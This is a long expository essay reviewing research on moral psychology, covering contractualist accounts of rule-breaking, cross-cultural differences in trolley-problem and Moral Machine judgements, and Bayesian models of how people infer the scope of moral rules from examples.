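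A change in people's answers does not prove that they thought harder. When more lives or money depend on breaking a rule, there is usually also a better reason to break it, so even someone who always weighs the rule against the outcome in the same way would break it more often. Bartels's students broke the rule more often when a sacrifice would save more people. To rule out this explanation, researchers could multiply the costs and benefits of breaking the rule by the same number, which raises the stakes without changing their ratio. They could also measure whether people take longer to decide.

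### Objections and possible tests

In a commentary published in June 2026, Peter Kardos (*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*) argues that the different ways of judging may be less hierarchical than the theory implies. He also thinks that which way a person uses doesn't depend only on their capacity for computation, partly because learned responses continue to influence decisions. Cushman's experiment with the fake gun supports this point, because participants didn't need difficult reasoning to see that firing it was safe.

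The theory can accommodate some of this, because it allows that people stick to learned rules and that self-interest affects when they question them. But it also needs to explain how people know when a shortcut will fail. If they have to imagine a negotiation to find out whether a rule gives the wrong answer, the rule saves them no effort. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *When rules are over-ruled* and suggest that people may start to bargain when a situation seems unusual. That would explain the case of the stranger at Hank's door, but it is less clear why an ordinary customer asking for a glass of tap water would prompt anyone to reconsider the rule about waiting in line.

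The theory is in danger of explaining any result. If people keep a rule, they are using a shortcut, and if they break it, they have decided that the shortcut was not good enough. Holyoak and Powell's theory has a similar weakness. The experiments on stakes reduce this danger somewhat, because participants could have relied on rules more as the stakes rose, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The study that found three groups of participants tested a model of this opposite pattern, and the model did not fit the answers.

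The theory is harder to test when researchers can choose which imaginary bargain to apply. A bargain between one employer and one desperate worker allows very low pay. But Levine and colleagues suggest that people may instead imagine bargaining over rules for the whole society without knowing whether they will be the employer or the worker, which could explain why people believe in equal rights. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they can explain either approval or disapproval of the same job. Researchers would have to say in advance which bargain people will imagine, and why.

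A riskier prediction from Levine and colleagues is that people feel stronger obligations towards someone who has many other relationships to turn to, because that person has more bargaining power. An experiment could describe two equally close friends who need the same help, one with many other friends and one with nobody else. If people feel more obliged to help the lonely friend, bargaining power cannot determine how much weight they give to each friend's welfare.

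## Which moral judgements differ between cultures and which do not

If moral rules partly reflect what people have agreed to, different societies may have agreed on different things. One society may have a rule that another lacks. Two societies may also share a rule but differ in whom it protects or what benefits justify breaking it. Every culture forbids some kinds of killing, for example, but as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) point out in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, cultures disagree about what counts as self-defence or provocation and which crimes deserve execution.

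### Which rules people hold

The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules from conventional ones. A conventional rule, such as a ban on chewing gum in class, depends on a particular group or authority. Moral rules concern harm, rights and justice, and apply regardless of what anyone in authority says. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, report that even very young children are sensitive to this difference. Children typically say that chewing gum would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. If people in every culture classed the same rules as moral, rules about harm would be universal and only conventions would vary.

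Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this idea in 1987 by comparing people in Chicago with people in Bhubaneswar, India. Many of the Indian participants thought it was seriously wrong for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, and they did not regard the rule as a custom that people could change. They also believed that the son's behaviour would harm his father's soul, so Turiel and colleagues replied that the two groups might share a basic rule against harm and differ only in their beliefs about the consequences of the behaviour.

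In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to rule out differing beliefs about harm as an explanation for moral disagreement. They interviewed 360 people in Brazil and the United States about stories in which nobody gets hurt, such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. American college students mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or personal choice, but many poorer participants in both countries thought them morally wrong, and beliefs about harm did not explain the difference. Judgements differed more by social class than by country, so a comparison of students alone would have missed much of the disagreement.

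Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) looked instead for harmful acts that people excuse when custom allows them. In one of their stories, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. About half the participants said this was acceptable on a ship 300 years ago, when it was common and legal, but very few said it was acceptable today. Turiel's defenders replied that the distinction is about unjust harm, and that some participants may not have considered the earlier whipping unjust. People in many societies probably treat some rules as ones no authority can change, but the evidence that these are always the rules about harm is much weaker.

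Haidt and colleagues later proposed moral foundations theory. In its best-known version, people everywhere are predisposed to learn rules about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but societies develop these five foundations to different degrees. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) summarises research consistent with this, in which Western societies put more emphasis on individual rights and other societies put more on communal duties and spiritual purity. In the United States, liberals stress care and fairness while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly, which also supports the theory.

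However, in some countries, answers to the theory's main questionnaire do not fall neatly into five groups, and a newer version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Kurt Gray and others argue that people who condemn "impure" acts usually think the acts do harm, an argument similar to Turiel's reply to Shweder.

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues think that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. They found 962 passages that recorded a moral judgement of such behaviour, and the judgement was favourable in all but one. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

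This is strong evidence that people value cooperation very widely. But because the researchers searched only for cooperative behaviour, their results do not show how much of each society's morality consists of other things, such as food taboos. Two societies can also disagree about who owns a field even if both value respect for property.

### To whom the rules apply

In one Indian study that Sachdeva and colleagues describe, participants appealed to the unity of life, a principle that links humans with animals and plants. Someone who accepts it may apply a rule against harm far more widely than someone who thinks only of people. In another study, Taiwanese participants' moral reasoning scores depended on whether they considered a dilemma as a son or as a father. In Confucian cultures, people's duties to each other depend largely on closeness and status. Closeness matters in the West too,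 but these examples suggest it may not matter equally everywhere. Some rules are also parochial, meaning they apply only to members of certain groups, so learning one includes learning whom it covers.

The largest survey of whose lives people would save used the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. The possible victims differed in number, age, sex and social status, among other things, and some were crossing the road illegally. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, using about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

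People worldwide tended to prefer saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

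The survey shows whom people would save when somebody has to die, but not whom they think a rule against killing protects. Someone who would save a child before a pensioner may still think that murdering one is as wrong as murdering the other.

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* suggests that people in different countries put similar values on other people's lives. It used Americans' ratings to predict the choices of British and Chinese students. In the first experiment, with 32 British students, the random-walk model explained 88% of the variation in average choices and response times when its starting point lay 10% of the way towards doing nothing. For the Chinese students, it explained only 32% with a neutral starting point, but 93% with one 57% of the way towards doing nothing. The Chinese students therefore seemed to value the people in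 the dilemmas much as the Americans did, but to be far more reluctant to intervene.

The researchers used general categories such as "a nun" or "an astronaut" because more specific examples can mean different things in different cultures. They note that a cow is probably worth more to a Hindu than to a Christian. They also replaced "gang member" with "hooligan" for British participants. These precautions were reasonable, but they excluded the cases in which values are most likely to differ. People in three countries would rather save an orphan than a terrorist, which is unsurprising.

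### When the harm is an accident

Societies also differ in how far they excuse someone who breaks a rule by accident. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) studied ten societies, eight of them small-scale communities of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. Participants judged people who did something harmful, such as poisoning a water supply or taking someone else's bag, either on purpose or by mistake. Intentions greatly affected judgements in Los Angeles but had very little effect on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia thought poisoning the water was extremely bad whether or not it was deliberate.

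On Yasawa, people generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking. Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) found that Yasawans judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first asked them to think about people's thoughts, they judged failed attempts more harshly. So Yasawans can take intentions into account, but their customs seem to draw their attention to what happened.

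The Yasawans' focus on outcomes does not make them more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save five. Blaming someone for the harm they caused is different from thinking that a greater benefit would have justified it, so a society could often do the first but rarely the second.

### How much weight outcomes get

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three trolley cases: the switch, Thomson's looping track and the footbridge. Awad and colleagues analysed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries, who judged all three cases in one of ten languages. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. Acceptance followed this order in every country.

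In an earlier, smaller project covering 19 countries, people in only 11 were reliably more willing to make the sacrifice in the switch case than in the loop case. In two countries with very small samples, people were slightly more willing in the loop case. Awad and colleagues found that the gap between the switch and loop cases varied less among countries with larger samples, so much of the apparent variation was probably chance. But the gap between the loop and footbridge cases varied more among countries with larger samples, so culture probably affects how people judge pushing someone.

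Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, ran a more direct test of the effect of pushing. They recruited 27,502 people from 45 countries, which they divided into Western, Southern and Eastern groups. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how acceptable a killing was. In the trolley stories, using physical force against the victim lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones.

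In Western countries, the use of force affected moral judgements more when the victim's death was a means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. Bago and colleagues could not tell whether the same was true in Eastern countries, because only 323 participants from those countries met their criteria for this comparison. They had planned to include at least 1,800 people from each group.

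Awad and colleagues think that the universal order of the three cases reflects basic cognitive processes, not cultural norms. But all societies regulate violence, so children everywhere probably find out that pushing people has bad results. If Cushman is right that people learn aversions this way, the switch case would be easier to accept than the footbridge case in all 42 countries, even if nobody is born with a dislike of pushing.

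People everywhere are more willing to throw the switch than to push the man, but the share who accept each action varies between cultures. In a study by Ahlenius and Tännsjö that Jiang and Harvey cite, 81% of Americans and 52% of Chinese participants would throw the switch, while 39% and 22% would push the man. Jiang and Harvey compared 94 Chinese adults with their 94 English participants. The Chinese participants were less favourable to the sacrifice in the switch case, but the two groups did not differ reliably in the footbridge case. Within each group, answers were similar whether the train would kill people or only injure them without lasting consequences.

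Comparing the United States with China probably exaggerates the difference between East and West. In Awad and colleagues' data, the United States is one of the Western countries where people accept sacrifices most often, while China and Japan are among the Asian countries where they do so least often.

### Why acceptance varies

Awad and colleagues examined whether relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships, could explain the differences. People tend to trust someone less if that person endorses sacrificing one life to save several. Losing a friend's trust does more harm where it is hard to make new friends, so people there may avoid such views or never come to hold them. Across the 23 countries with data, acceptance of the sacrifice was higher in countries with higher relational mobility, with correlations of 0.67 in the switch case, 0.56 in the loop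 case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. The association remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, religiosity and national income.

The opposite result was also plausible, because where people can easily change friends, they have to compete to be chosen, which could make it more important to seem trustworthy. The data count against that idea, but they support the original explanation less strongly than the correlations suggest. The pattern comes mostly from six Asian countries, which differ from the other countries in many other ways. The evidence that people distrust those who endorse sacrifices also comes from Western societies with high relational mobility, so researchers still need to show that it holds where mobility is low. Iyad Rahwan, one of the study's authors, said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw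 a clear causal link.

Jiang and Harvey's results only partly fit an explanation based on reputation. Their Chinese and English participants gave similar estimates of how many other people would find the sacrifice acceptable, but the Chinese participants were less willing to make it themselves. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. This is a guess, since the experiment did not measure how much participants cared.

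In another study, Chinese participants who would leave the switch alone most often explained that they had no right to intervene. Someone who gives this reason may care about the five lives as much as a person who would throw the switch, but think the decision belongs to somebody else, such as a railway official. The apparent difference between cultures in how much weight people give to outcomes may therefore be a difference in who they think has permission to act.

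For the trolley stories, Bago and colleagues found no clear evidence that collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual, explains differences between countries. They had predicted that force and intention would matter more in collectivist countries. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.2, so the data hardly favoured either hypothesis. They also found no evidence that people in collectivist countries were less accepting of sacrifices in general.

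Gawronski and Ng describe a study that used the CNI model to compare 392 American and Japanese participants. As the researchers had predicted, the Japanese participants had a stronger preference for inaction (I). The researchers thought this was because Japanese people see themselves as more closely connected to others. But the Americans scored higher on a questionnaire about such connections, and the scores were unrelated to C, N or I.

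In a second study, Japanese participants again preferred inaction more strongly than Americans did, but Chinese participants did not. The Americans were also more sensitive to norms than either group. Neither result fits the common view that East Asians reject sacrifices because they care more about moral rules. However, the first study found no difference in sensitivity to norms between Americans and Japanese, so the evidence on norms is inconsistent.

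The second study also seems to conflict with the large shift towards doing nothing that the valuation study found among Chinese students, but the two studies may have measured different things. In the valuation study, intervening always meant killing someone, so its starting point combines reluctance to act with reluctance to kill. The CNI model separates these two kinds of reluctance, but its I score is unreliable. The reason Chinese participants are less willing to throw the switch will remain unclear until researchers give the same people both tests.

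### What can create a difference or hide one

People who answer moral surveys online often differ from the rest of their country's population. Of the about 20,000 participants in Awad and colleagues' trolley study who gave personal details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The results may therefore understate cultural differences, since young, college-educated people who enjoy online moral puzzles may have more in common with each other than with older people in their own countries. The participants' youth may also partly explain why half of them would push the man, because acceptance of such sacrifices has risen among younger generations.

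Small samples can also make cultures appear to differ. In *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016) proposed that Russia's more collectivist culture might affect moral judgement, and found that Russians accepted sacrifices less often than people from the United States, Canada and Britain. Ahlenius and Tännsjö's larger comparison of Russians and Americans did not confirm this difference.

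Removing unsuitable participants is only a partial solution. Bago and colleagues excluded 81% of their sample from the main analysis, mostly because people already knew about trolley problems or had failed attention checks. This may have removed more of the educated participants, who could have met the dilemmas at college, and more of those who found the text hard to follow. When the researchers put everyone back in, most of the results stayed the same, but one possible similarity between the groups became easier to see. There was now strong evidence that force and intention interact in Eastern countries too, at least in the trolley stories.

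Researchers can mistake confusion for a cultural difference. People who misunderstand a story may give similar answers to two versions that others would judge differently, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that intention or force matters less in their culture. About 19% of participants in Eastern countries found the dilemmas confusing, compared with 9% in Western countries. Bago and colleagues suspect that some participants struggled with a second set of dilemmas, about a speedboat, originally written for Americans. Researchers can reduce the problem by using stories that people already know, as some have done in Iran.

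Translation could also introduce errors, so both Awad and colleagues and Jiang and Harvey had their stories translated and then translated back to check them. The language itself might matter too, since several studies found that people gave more consequence-based answers to dilemmas in a foreign language than in their own. *Sex Differences in Utilitarian versus Deontological Judgments in the Second Language* tested this with 710 Iranians who spoke Persian and English. In each of six scenarios, participants could do nothing, cause harm directly to save more people, or cause it indirectly.

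People who answered in English gave more consequence-based answers overall. But this effect was not robust once the analysis allowed for differences between the scenarios, so it might not appear with new scenarios. Men gave more consequence-based answers than women, and this difference was robust.

According to Gawronski and Ng, an analysis that combined earlier studies found that using a foreign language had a very small effect in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim, such as the footbridge case, and no reliable effect in others. The combined results of five studies that used the CNI model with Polish, German, English and Iranian bilinguals showed no reliable effect on C, N or I. Language is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Americans and Chinese in the switch case.

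Sachdeva and colleagues argue that the search for universal principles can hide differences. Their main example is Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people begin by trying to avoid punishment and may eventually reason from universal ethical principles. Kohlberg believed that everyone goes through the same stages in the same order. When John Snarey reviewed studies of 27 cultural groups in 1985, he found no one at the highest level in any of the eight tribal or village societies. In Ladakh, in northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, probably because the scoring system did not account for Buddhist ideas about cooperation and nonviolence.

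Later researchers mostly stopped scoring people's reasons and instead studied their quick judgements of short stories. This avoids some of Kohlberg's problems, but the researchers still choose the stories. For example, they took the trolley cases from English-speaking philosophers. People in 42 countries can rank these cases in the same order and still disagree about which everyday acts raise a moral question.

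## How a moral rule is inferred from a few examples

The Mbuti people of central Africa thought it was wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, take this example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. A Mbuti child had to learn whom the rule protected as well as what it forbade, and adults seldom spell out such limits. One analysis of conversations between parents and young children found that parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly, and when they did, they mostly said things like "no!" or "don't!"

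Suppose a girl knocks over another child's tower of blocks and her father says "don't do that!" His words could mean that she must not knock over towers, that she must not upset other children, or that she should also stop her brother from knocking towers over. Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules, and adults agree about many limits that nobody explained to them.

### An innate grammar or ordinary learning

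The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks children could not learn these limits from experience alone. He adapts Noam Chomsky's argument that children master grammatical rules too complex to work out from the sentences they hear, so part of the grammar must be innate. To judge in line with the doctrine of double effect, for instance, a person has to distinguish ends, means and side effects. Mikhail finds it implausible that children are taught to do this, and concludes that people are born with a moral grammar.

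*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that children learn the limits of rules much as they learn the meanings of words. Theresa Lopez, a co-author, describes a word-learning experiment in *Learning Moral Rules* (2018). Children aged three and four used a new word for dogs in general if they had heard it applied to one Dalmatian, but only for Dalmatians if they had heard it applied to three. Both meanings fit the examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence for all three dogs to be Dalmatians.

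### The size principle

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a coincidence is as evidence. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some examples is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it seemed beforehand) multiplied by its likelihood (how probable the examples would be if it were true). So for a narrow and a wide rule:

P(narrow | examples) ÷ P(wide | examples) = [P(narrow) ÷ P(wide)] × [P(examples | narrow) ÷ P(examples | wide)]

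Suppose someone picks each example at random from everything the rule forbids. If the rule forbids 50 things, each has a 1 in 50 chance of being the example. For a rule of any size and n independent examples, the likelihood is:

P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ size of the rule)ⁿ

The last term of the first equation is then (size of wide rule ÷ size of narrow rule)ⁿ. This is the size principle, by which each further example adds the most support to the narrowest rule that fits all the examples.

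Nichols and colleagues illustrate this inference with dice. Someone rolls either a four-sided or a ten-sided die and gets 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1. Each roll is 2.5 times as probable with the four-sided die, so the whole sequence is about 1,526 (2.5⁸) times as probable. The ten-sided die could have produced these rolls, but few people would guess that it did.

The principle depends on how the learner thinks the examples came about. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) explicitly assumes that learners take violations to be random samples from the true rule. A father who reacts to whatever his daughter happens to do is not sampling this way. She is equally likely to knock over a tower whichever rule he has in mind, and both the narrow and the wide rule forbid it, so his scolding gives her no reason to prefer the narrow one.

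A learner could infer a rule's limits by noticing what a teacher allows. Lopez describes a child who is scolded more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. The difference gives the child evidence that causing harm matters more than allowing it, even if nobody chose the examples at random.

### Rules against causing harm and rules against allowing it

An act-based rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. A wider rule forbids both, so the size principle favours the act-based rule as long as every example is of someone causing the outcome. The same reasoning applies to double effect, since the harms people intend are a subset of those they foresee.

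Jonathan Baron describes the experiments by Nichols and colleagues in *Learning social rules* (2016). Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every example was an act that caused an outcome, participants applied the rule to other acts with similar results, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the examples.

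A single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer an act-based rule. The size principle alone does not easily explain this. If there were as many ways to allow the outcome as to cause it, one example would only double the odds in favour of the act-based rule, and four would multiply them by 16. Each example would raise the odds more if there were many more ways to allow the outcome than to cause it, but it is unclear how to count them. Participants probably expected an act-based rule from the start.

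Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that this expectation is learned. They call it an overhypothesis, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like. If most of the rules people learn are act-based, they will expect the next one to be too.

Suppose a learner starts by treating every possible proportion of act-based rules as equally likely. After learning m rules, k of them act-based, the learner should expect the next one to be act-based with probability (k + 1) ÷ (m + 2). After 20 rules, all act-based, this probability is 21/22, or odds of 21 to 1. A single example of someone causing the outcome then doubles the odds to 42 to 1, which is high enough to explain why participants needed only one example.

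Ayars and Nichols tested the idea in three studies. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three rules against allowing an outcome. Those who learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think a further rule also forbade allowing. In the second, learning three such rules had more effect than learning one. The formula gives the same pattern, with a probability of 2/3 after one rule and 4/5 after three. In the third, participants who had read about laws that punish people for accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

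These results show that people's expectations about rules can change quickly, but they are weaker evidence of where the original expectation came from, since an innate bias could also weaken in response to evidence. And someone who had learned 100 act-based rules over their life should hardly have been affected by three of another kind, because under the formula the next rule would have only a 4% chance of forbidding omissions. Participants therefore seem to have treated the rules in the experiment as a new system that might differ from the rules they already knew.

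Comparing societies would be a better test. Children on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where people judge harmful accidents severely, should be quicker than American children to assume that a new rule covers accidents.

If Ayars and Nichols are right, a learned act-based rule could explain why many people refuse to divert a food convoy from 100 people to 1,000. Cushman's theory attributes the same reluctance to a learned aversion to harmful acts. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May reports that Nichols answers such theories by arguing that parents simply tell children that something is wrong, and that it would be cruel to let them find out through punishment. May thinks children learn both ways. They hear "don't lie", and later discover that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one does not hurt much.

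Baron accepts that people learn arbitrary rules the way Nichols and colleagues describe, but thinks moral rules should not be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for may find that it would serve its purpose better if it also covered omissions, just as a legislator might close a loophole in a law. A person who only learns what others teach cannot improve the rules. This is mainly an argument about how people ought to think, but it also suggests an experiment. Researchers could tell participants the purpose of a rule, choosing a purpose that would be defeated as much by allowing the outcome as by causing it. Participants who reason as Baron recommends would then extend the rule to omissions, even if every example they had seen was an act.

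### Learning whom a rule covers

Many psychologists attribute parochial rules to a bias towards thinking in terms of groups. Steven Roberts and colleagues told children about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. Each group ate berries of a different colour. Most of the children said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' kind of berry. Roberts and colleagues concluded that when children learn what a group usually does, they disapprove fairly automatically of members who do something else.

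Partington and colleagues (2023) tested whether statistical learning could produce parochial rules without such a bias. They showed 480 American online workers a picture of an island with about 100 inhabitants. In three of the four versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about 35% of each group wore a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group, each with the message "This is against the rule." That group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the population in these three versions, and all of it in the fourth.

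Participants then judged whether other individuals, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, were breaking the rule. They did the same with hats instead of ribbons. A response counted as parochial if the participant applied the rule to the group in the video but not to the other group or the Zorg. Excluding the 12% of responses that the researchers could not interpret, 54% were parochial when the group in the video made up 20% of the islanders, 45% when it made up half, 43% when it made up 80% and 19% when it was the only group.

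The size principle predicts this pattern. If ribbons are forbidden to everyone, all four offenders are very unlikely to come from a small minority by chance, but much more likely to come from a large majority. A group bias could not explain the differences between the three mixed islands, because both groups wore ribbons equally often on all three.

The size of the effect fits the theory less well. Suppose a learner thinks at first that a parochial and an inclusive rule are equally likely, and treats the four examples as independent draws in which the same individual could appear twice. If the group makes up 20% of the ribbon-wearers, the four examples are (1 ÷ 0.2)⁴ = 625 times as probable under the parochial rule. The learner should therefore give the inclusive rule a probability of 1 ÷ 626, or about 0.2%. The table compares this unbiased learner with the adults:

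| Group's share of islanders | Likelihood ratio for a parochial rule | Unbiased learner's probability of an inclusive rule | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Prior odds for an inclusive rule needed to match the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 | 0.2% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 16 | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 29% | 48% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |

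(On the island with only one group, the adults' figure is for an unfamiliar individual.)

Partington and colleagues' model gives the same probabilities, apart from rounding. It makes both rules very slightly smaller so that the inclusive rule's likelihood doesn't equal 1, but this adjustment cancels out when one likelihood is divided by the other. The four individuals highlighted in the video were also all different, which makes the gap even larger. On the island with 7 ribbon-wearing Glerks and 28 ribbon-wearing Hibbles, the chance of picking four different Glerks is 1 in 1,496.

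Partington and colleagues conclude that people have an inclusive bias: they expect rules to apply to everyone. Without some such expectation, a learner who follows the size principle would infer a rule that forbids only the cases already seen, because that is the narrowest rule that fits the evidence. But no single strength of bias matches the adults' answers. In their 2020 analysis of the same data, they tried prior odds from 2 to 1 up to 200 to 1 in favour of an inclusive rule. Odds of 200 to 1 predict 24% inclusive answers for the smallest group, close to the actual 28%, but 93% when the groups are equal, far above the actual 39%. People's prior odds may differ, but a model that lets them vary freely could fit almost any set of answers that became more inclusive as the group grew.

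Alternatively, the adults may have underestimated how much they could learn from the examples. If learners with no inclusive bias gave the four examples together only as much weight as 0.6 of an independent example, the predicted figures for the three mixed islands would be 28%, 40% and 47%, almost exactly what the researchers found. Giving the examples so little weight would be reasonable for participants who doubted that the offenders in the video had been picked at random, since its maker might have started with the Glerks. Telling participants how the examples had been chosen would show which explanation is right.

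### Why younger children include everyone

Partington and colleagues gave the task to 120 children aged five to eight, using the islands where the group in the video made up 20% or 80% of the population. Like adults, the seven- and eight-year-olds gave more parochial responses when the group was the minority (33% of scorable responses) than when it was the majority (18%). Among the five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8% and 15%, and about 60% of responses applied the rule to everyone whether the group was the minority or the majority.

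The youngest children provide better evidence of an inclusive bias than the adults. When the offenders came from the small minority, these children applied the rule to the other group 66% of the time. A learner who began with equal odds would do so at most 50% of the time, however little attention they paid to the evidence.

Younger children seem to have the statistical ability. In an earlier study, children of three and four saw someone take only blue flowers from a box that held mostly red circles, and inferred that the person liked blue flowers. Children may expect preferences to differ between people but rules to be the same for everyone, until they learn otherwise. Partington and colleagues also suggest that the children needed to know more about the two groups before they would think the groups had separate rules. Only about 30 children from each age group saw each version of the island,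 so the exact age of the change is uncertain.

These findings weaken the case for an automatic group bias. *Is children's norm learning rational?*, a review of 40 results from 1,369 children aged 4 to 13, argues that earlier researchers were wrong to count children as biased whenever they gave parochial answers more often than chance. If all the evidence concerns one group, even an unbiased learner should favour a rule limited to that group. Children's answers were either about as inclusive as the evidence supported or more so.

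These results don't rule out bias in favour of one's own group, because participants belonged to neither the Hibbles nor the Glerks. Such a bias could also affect which evidence people look for or see. The rules were about ribbons and hats, and other research suggests that children treat moral rules as more inclusive than conventional ones, so the results may not apply to a rule against stealing from outsiders.

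Agreement between people is another kind of evidence about how widely a rule applies. In several experiments in *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people used the level of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was true for everyone or only relative to some standard. May reports a comparison by Nichols, who imagines a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then hears people in films call it a summer month and realises that both can be right. A child who meets only people who share a moral rule has no such reason to think the rule is local.

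### Acts that no rule mentions

Rules leave most acts unmentioned, so a learner also needs a way to judge those acts. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), a rare collaboration between the two sides of the dispute, Stegall, Mikhail, Nichols and colleagues told participants about a farm with four barns and a book of rules for mice. Some of the 80 adults in the first experiment read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns. Others read that mice must not visit them. All then rated whether a mouse called Marky could visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible).

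The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions, replicating a result Nichols and Gerald Gaus published in 2018. So people do not always assume that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Nichols and Gaus's explanation is that people expect a helpful teacher who knows the rules not to list two permitted barns if mice could go anywhere. Mikhail had described both assumptions, that whatever is not forbidden is allowed and that whatever is not explicitly allowed is forbidden, as principles of moral grammar, but the experiment suggests that people can infer which one applies from the kind of rules they hear.

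Obligations were harder to interpret. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. On average, they thought that Marky was neither forbidden to visit the green one (2.68 on a scale where 6 meant "forbidden") nor required to (1.32). When the rules were obligations, children aged four to six drew the opposite conclusion from adults about unmentioned acts. Some of these inferences therefore change with age, whether because children learn more about how adults state rules or because their reasoning matures.

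### Learning rules by watching

Learners also see how people act when nobody states a rule or points out a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that children pick up much of what they know about norms without deliberate teaching. But people may all avoid something because they dislike it rather than because a norm forbids it. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) presents a model in which an act can result from a person's own desires or from a norm that everyone in the situation shares, and the learner infers the desires and the norm together.

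Suppose five people in a row take the long way round a lawn. Each would have a 95% chance of doing so if there were a norm against walking on the grass, and a 30% chance, from personal taste, if there were not. The five detours are then (0.95 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 318, times as probable with the norm as without it. They are much weaker evidence of a norm if the grass is wet, because all five might have avoided it for the same private reason.

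*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) applies a similar idea to populations of simulated agents. Each agent assumes that they all share a set of norms and infers those norms from the others' behaviour. The agents learned norms this way and passed them on to later generations. The method can therefore sustain a set of norms, but the simulations aren't evidence that people use it.

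Children seem to draw moral conclusions from what is common. In *Descriptive norms influence children’s injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues told American children aged six to nine that a behaviour was common or uncommon, and found that this influenced the children's beliefs about how people should behave.

### Learning how much each person counts

A person can learn what a moral rule forbids without learning how much weight to give it. In 2025, *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reported two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules from feedback on their decisions. They kept applying the rules after the feedback stopped, but chose the best outcome when a rule conflicted with it.

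Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how someone could learn the weights that other people give to the interests of relatives, friends and strangers. In their model, a person chooses between acts according to this sum:

value of an outcome = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × total of (a × welfare) for everyone else

Here c is the person's general concern for others, and a is how much a particular individual matters to them. The value of a is the sum of the weights of the principles that connect the two people, plus any special attachment between them. The principles for other people are kinship, membership of the same group, personal reciprocity, belonging to a wider community of cooperators, and simply being a person.

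A learner can infer from a person's choices how much weight they give to different moral considerations. Suppose Maria gives 10 units of benefit to her brother instead of 15 to a stranger, and that only two things matter to her choice: kinship, with weight K, and being a person, with weight P. Each unit then counts for K + P if it goes to her brother and P if it goes to the stranger. Her choice suggests that 10(K + P) is more than 15P, which means K is more than half of P. If she later gives 30 units to a stranger instead of 10 to her brother, K is probably less than twice P. The learner can now predict how Maria would treat a cousin whom neither of them has met. People in the model sometimes choose the less valuable option, so each decision makes some weights more likely but doesn't prove them.

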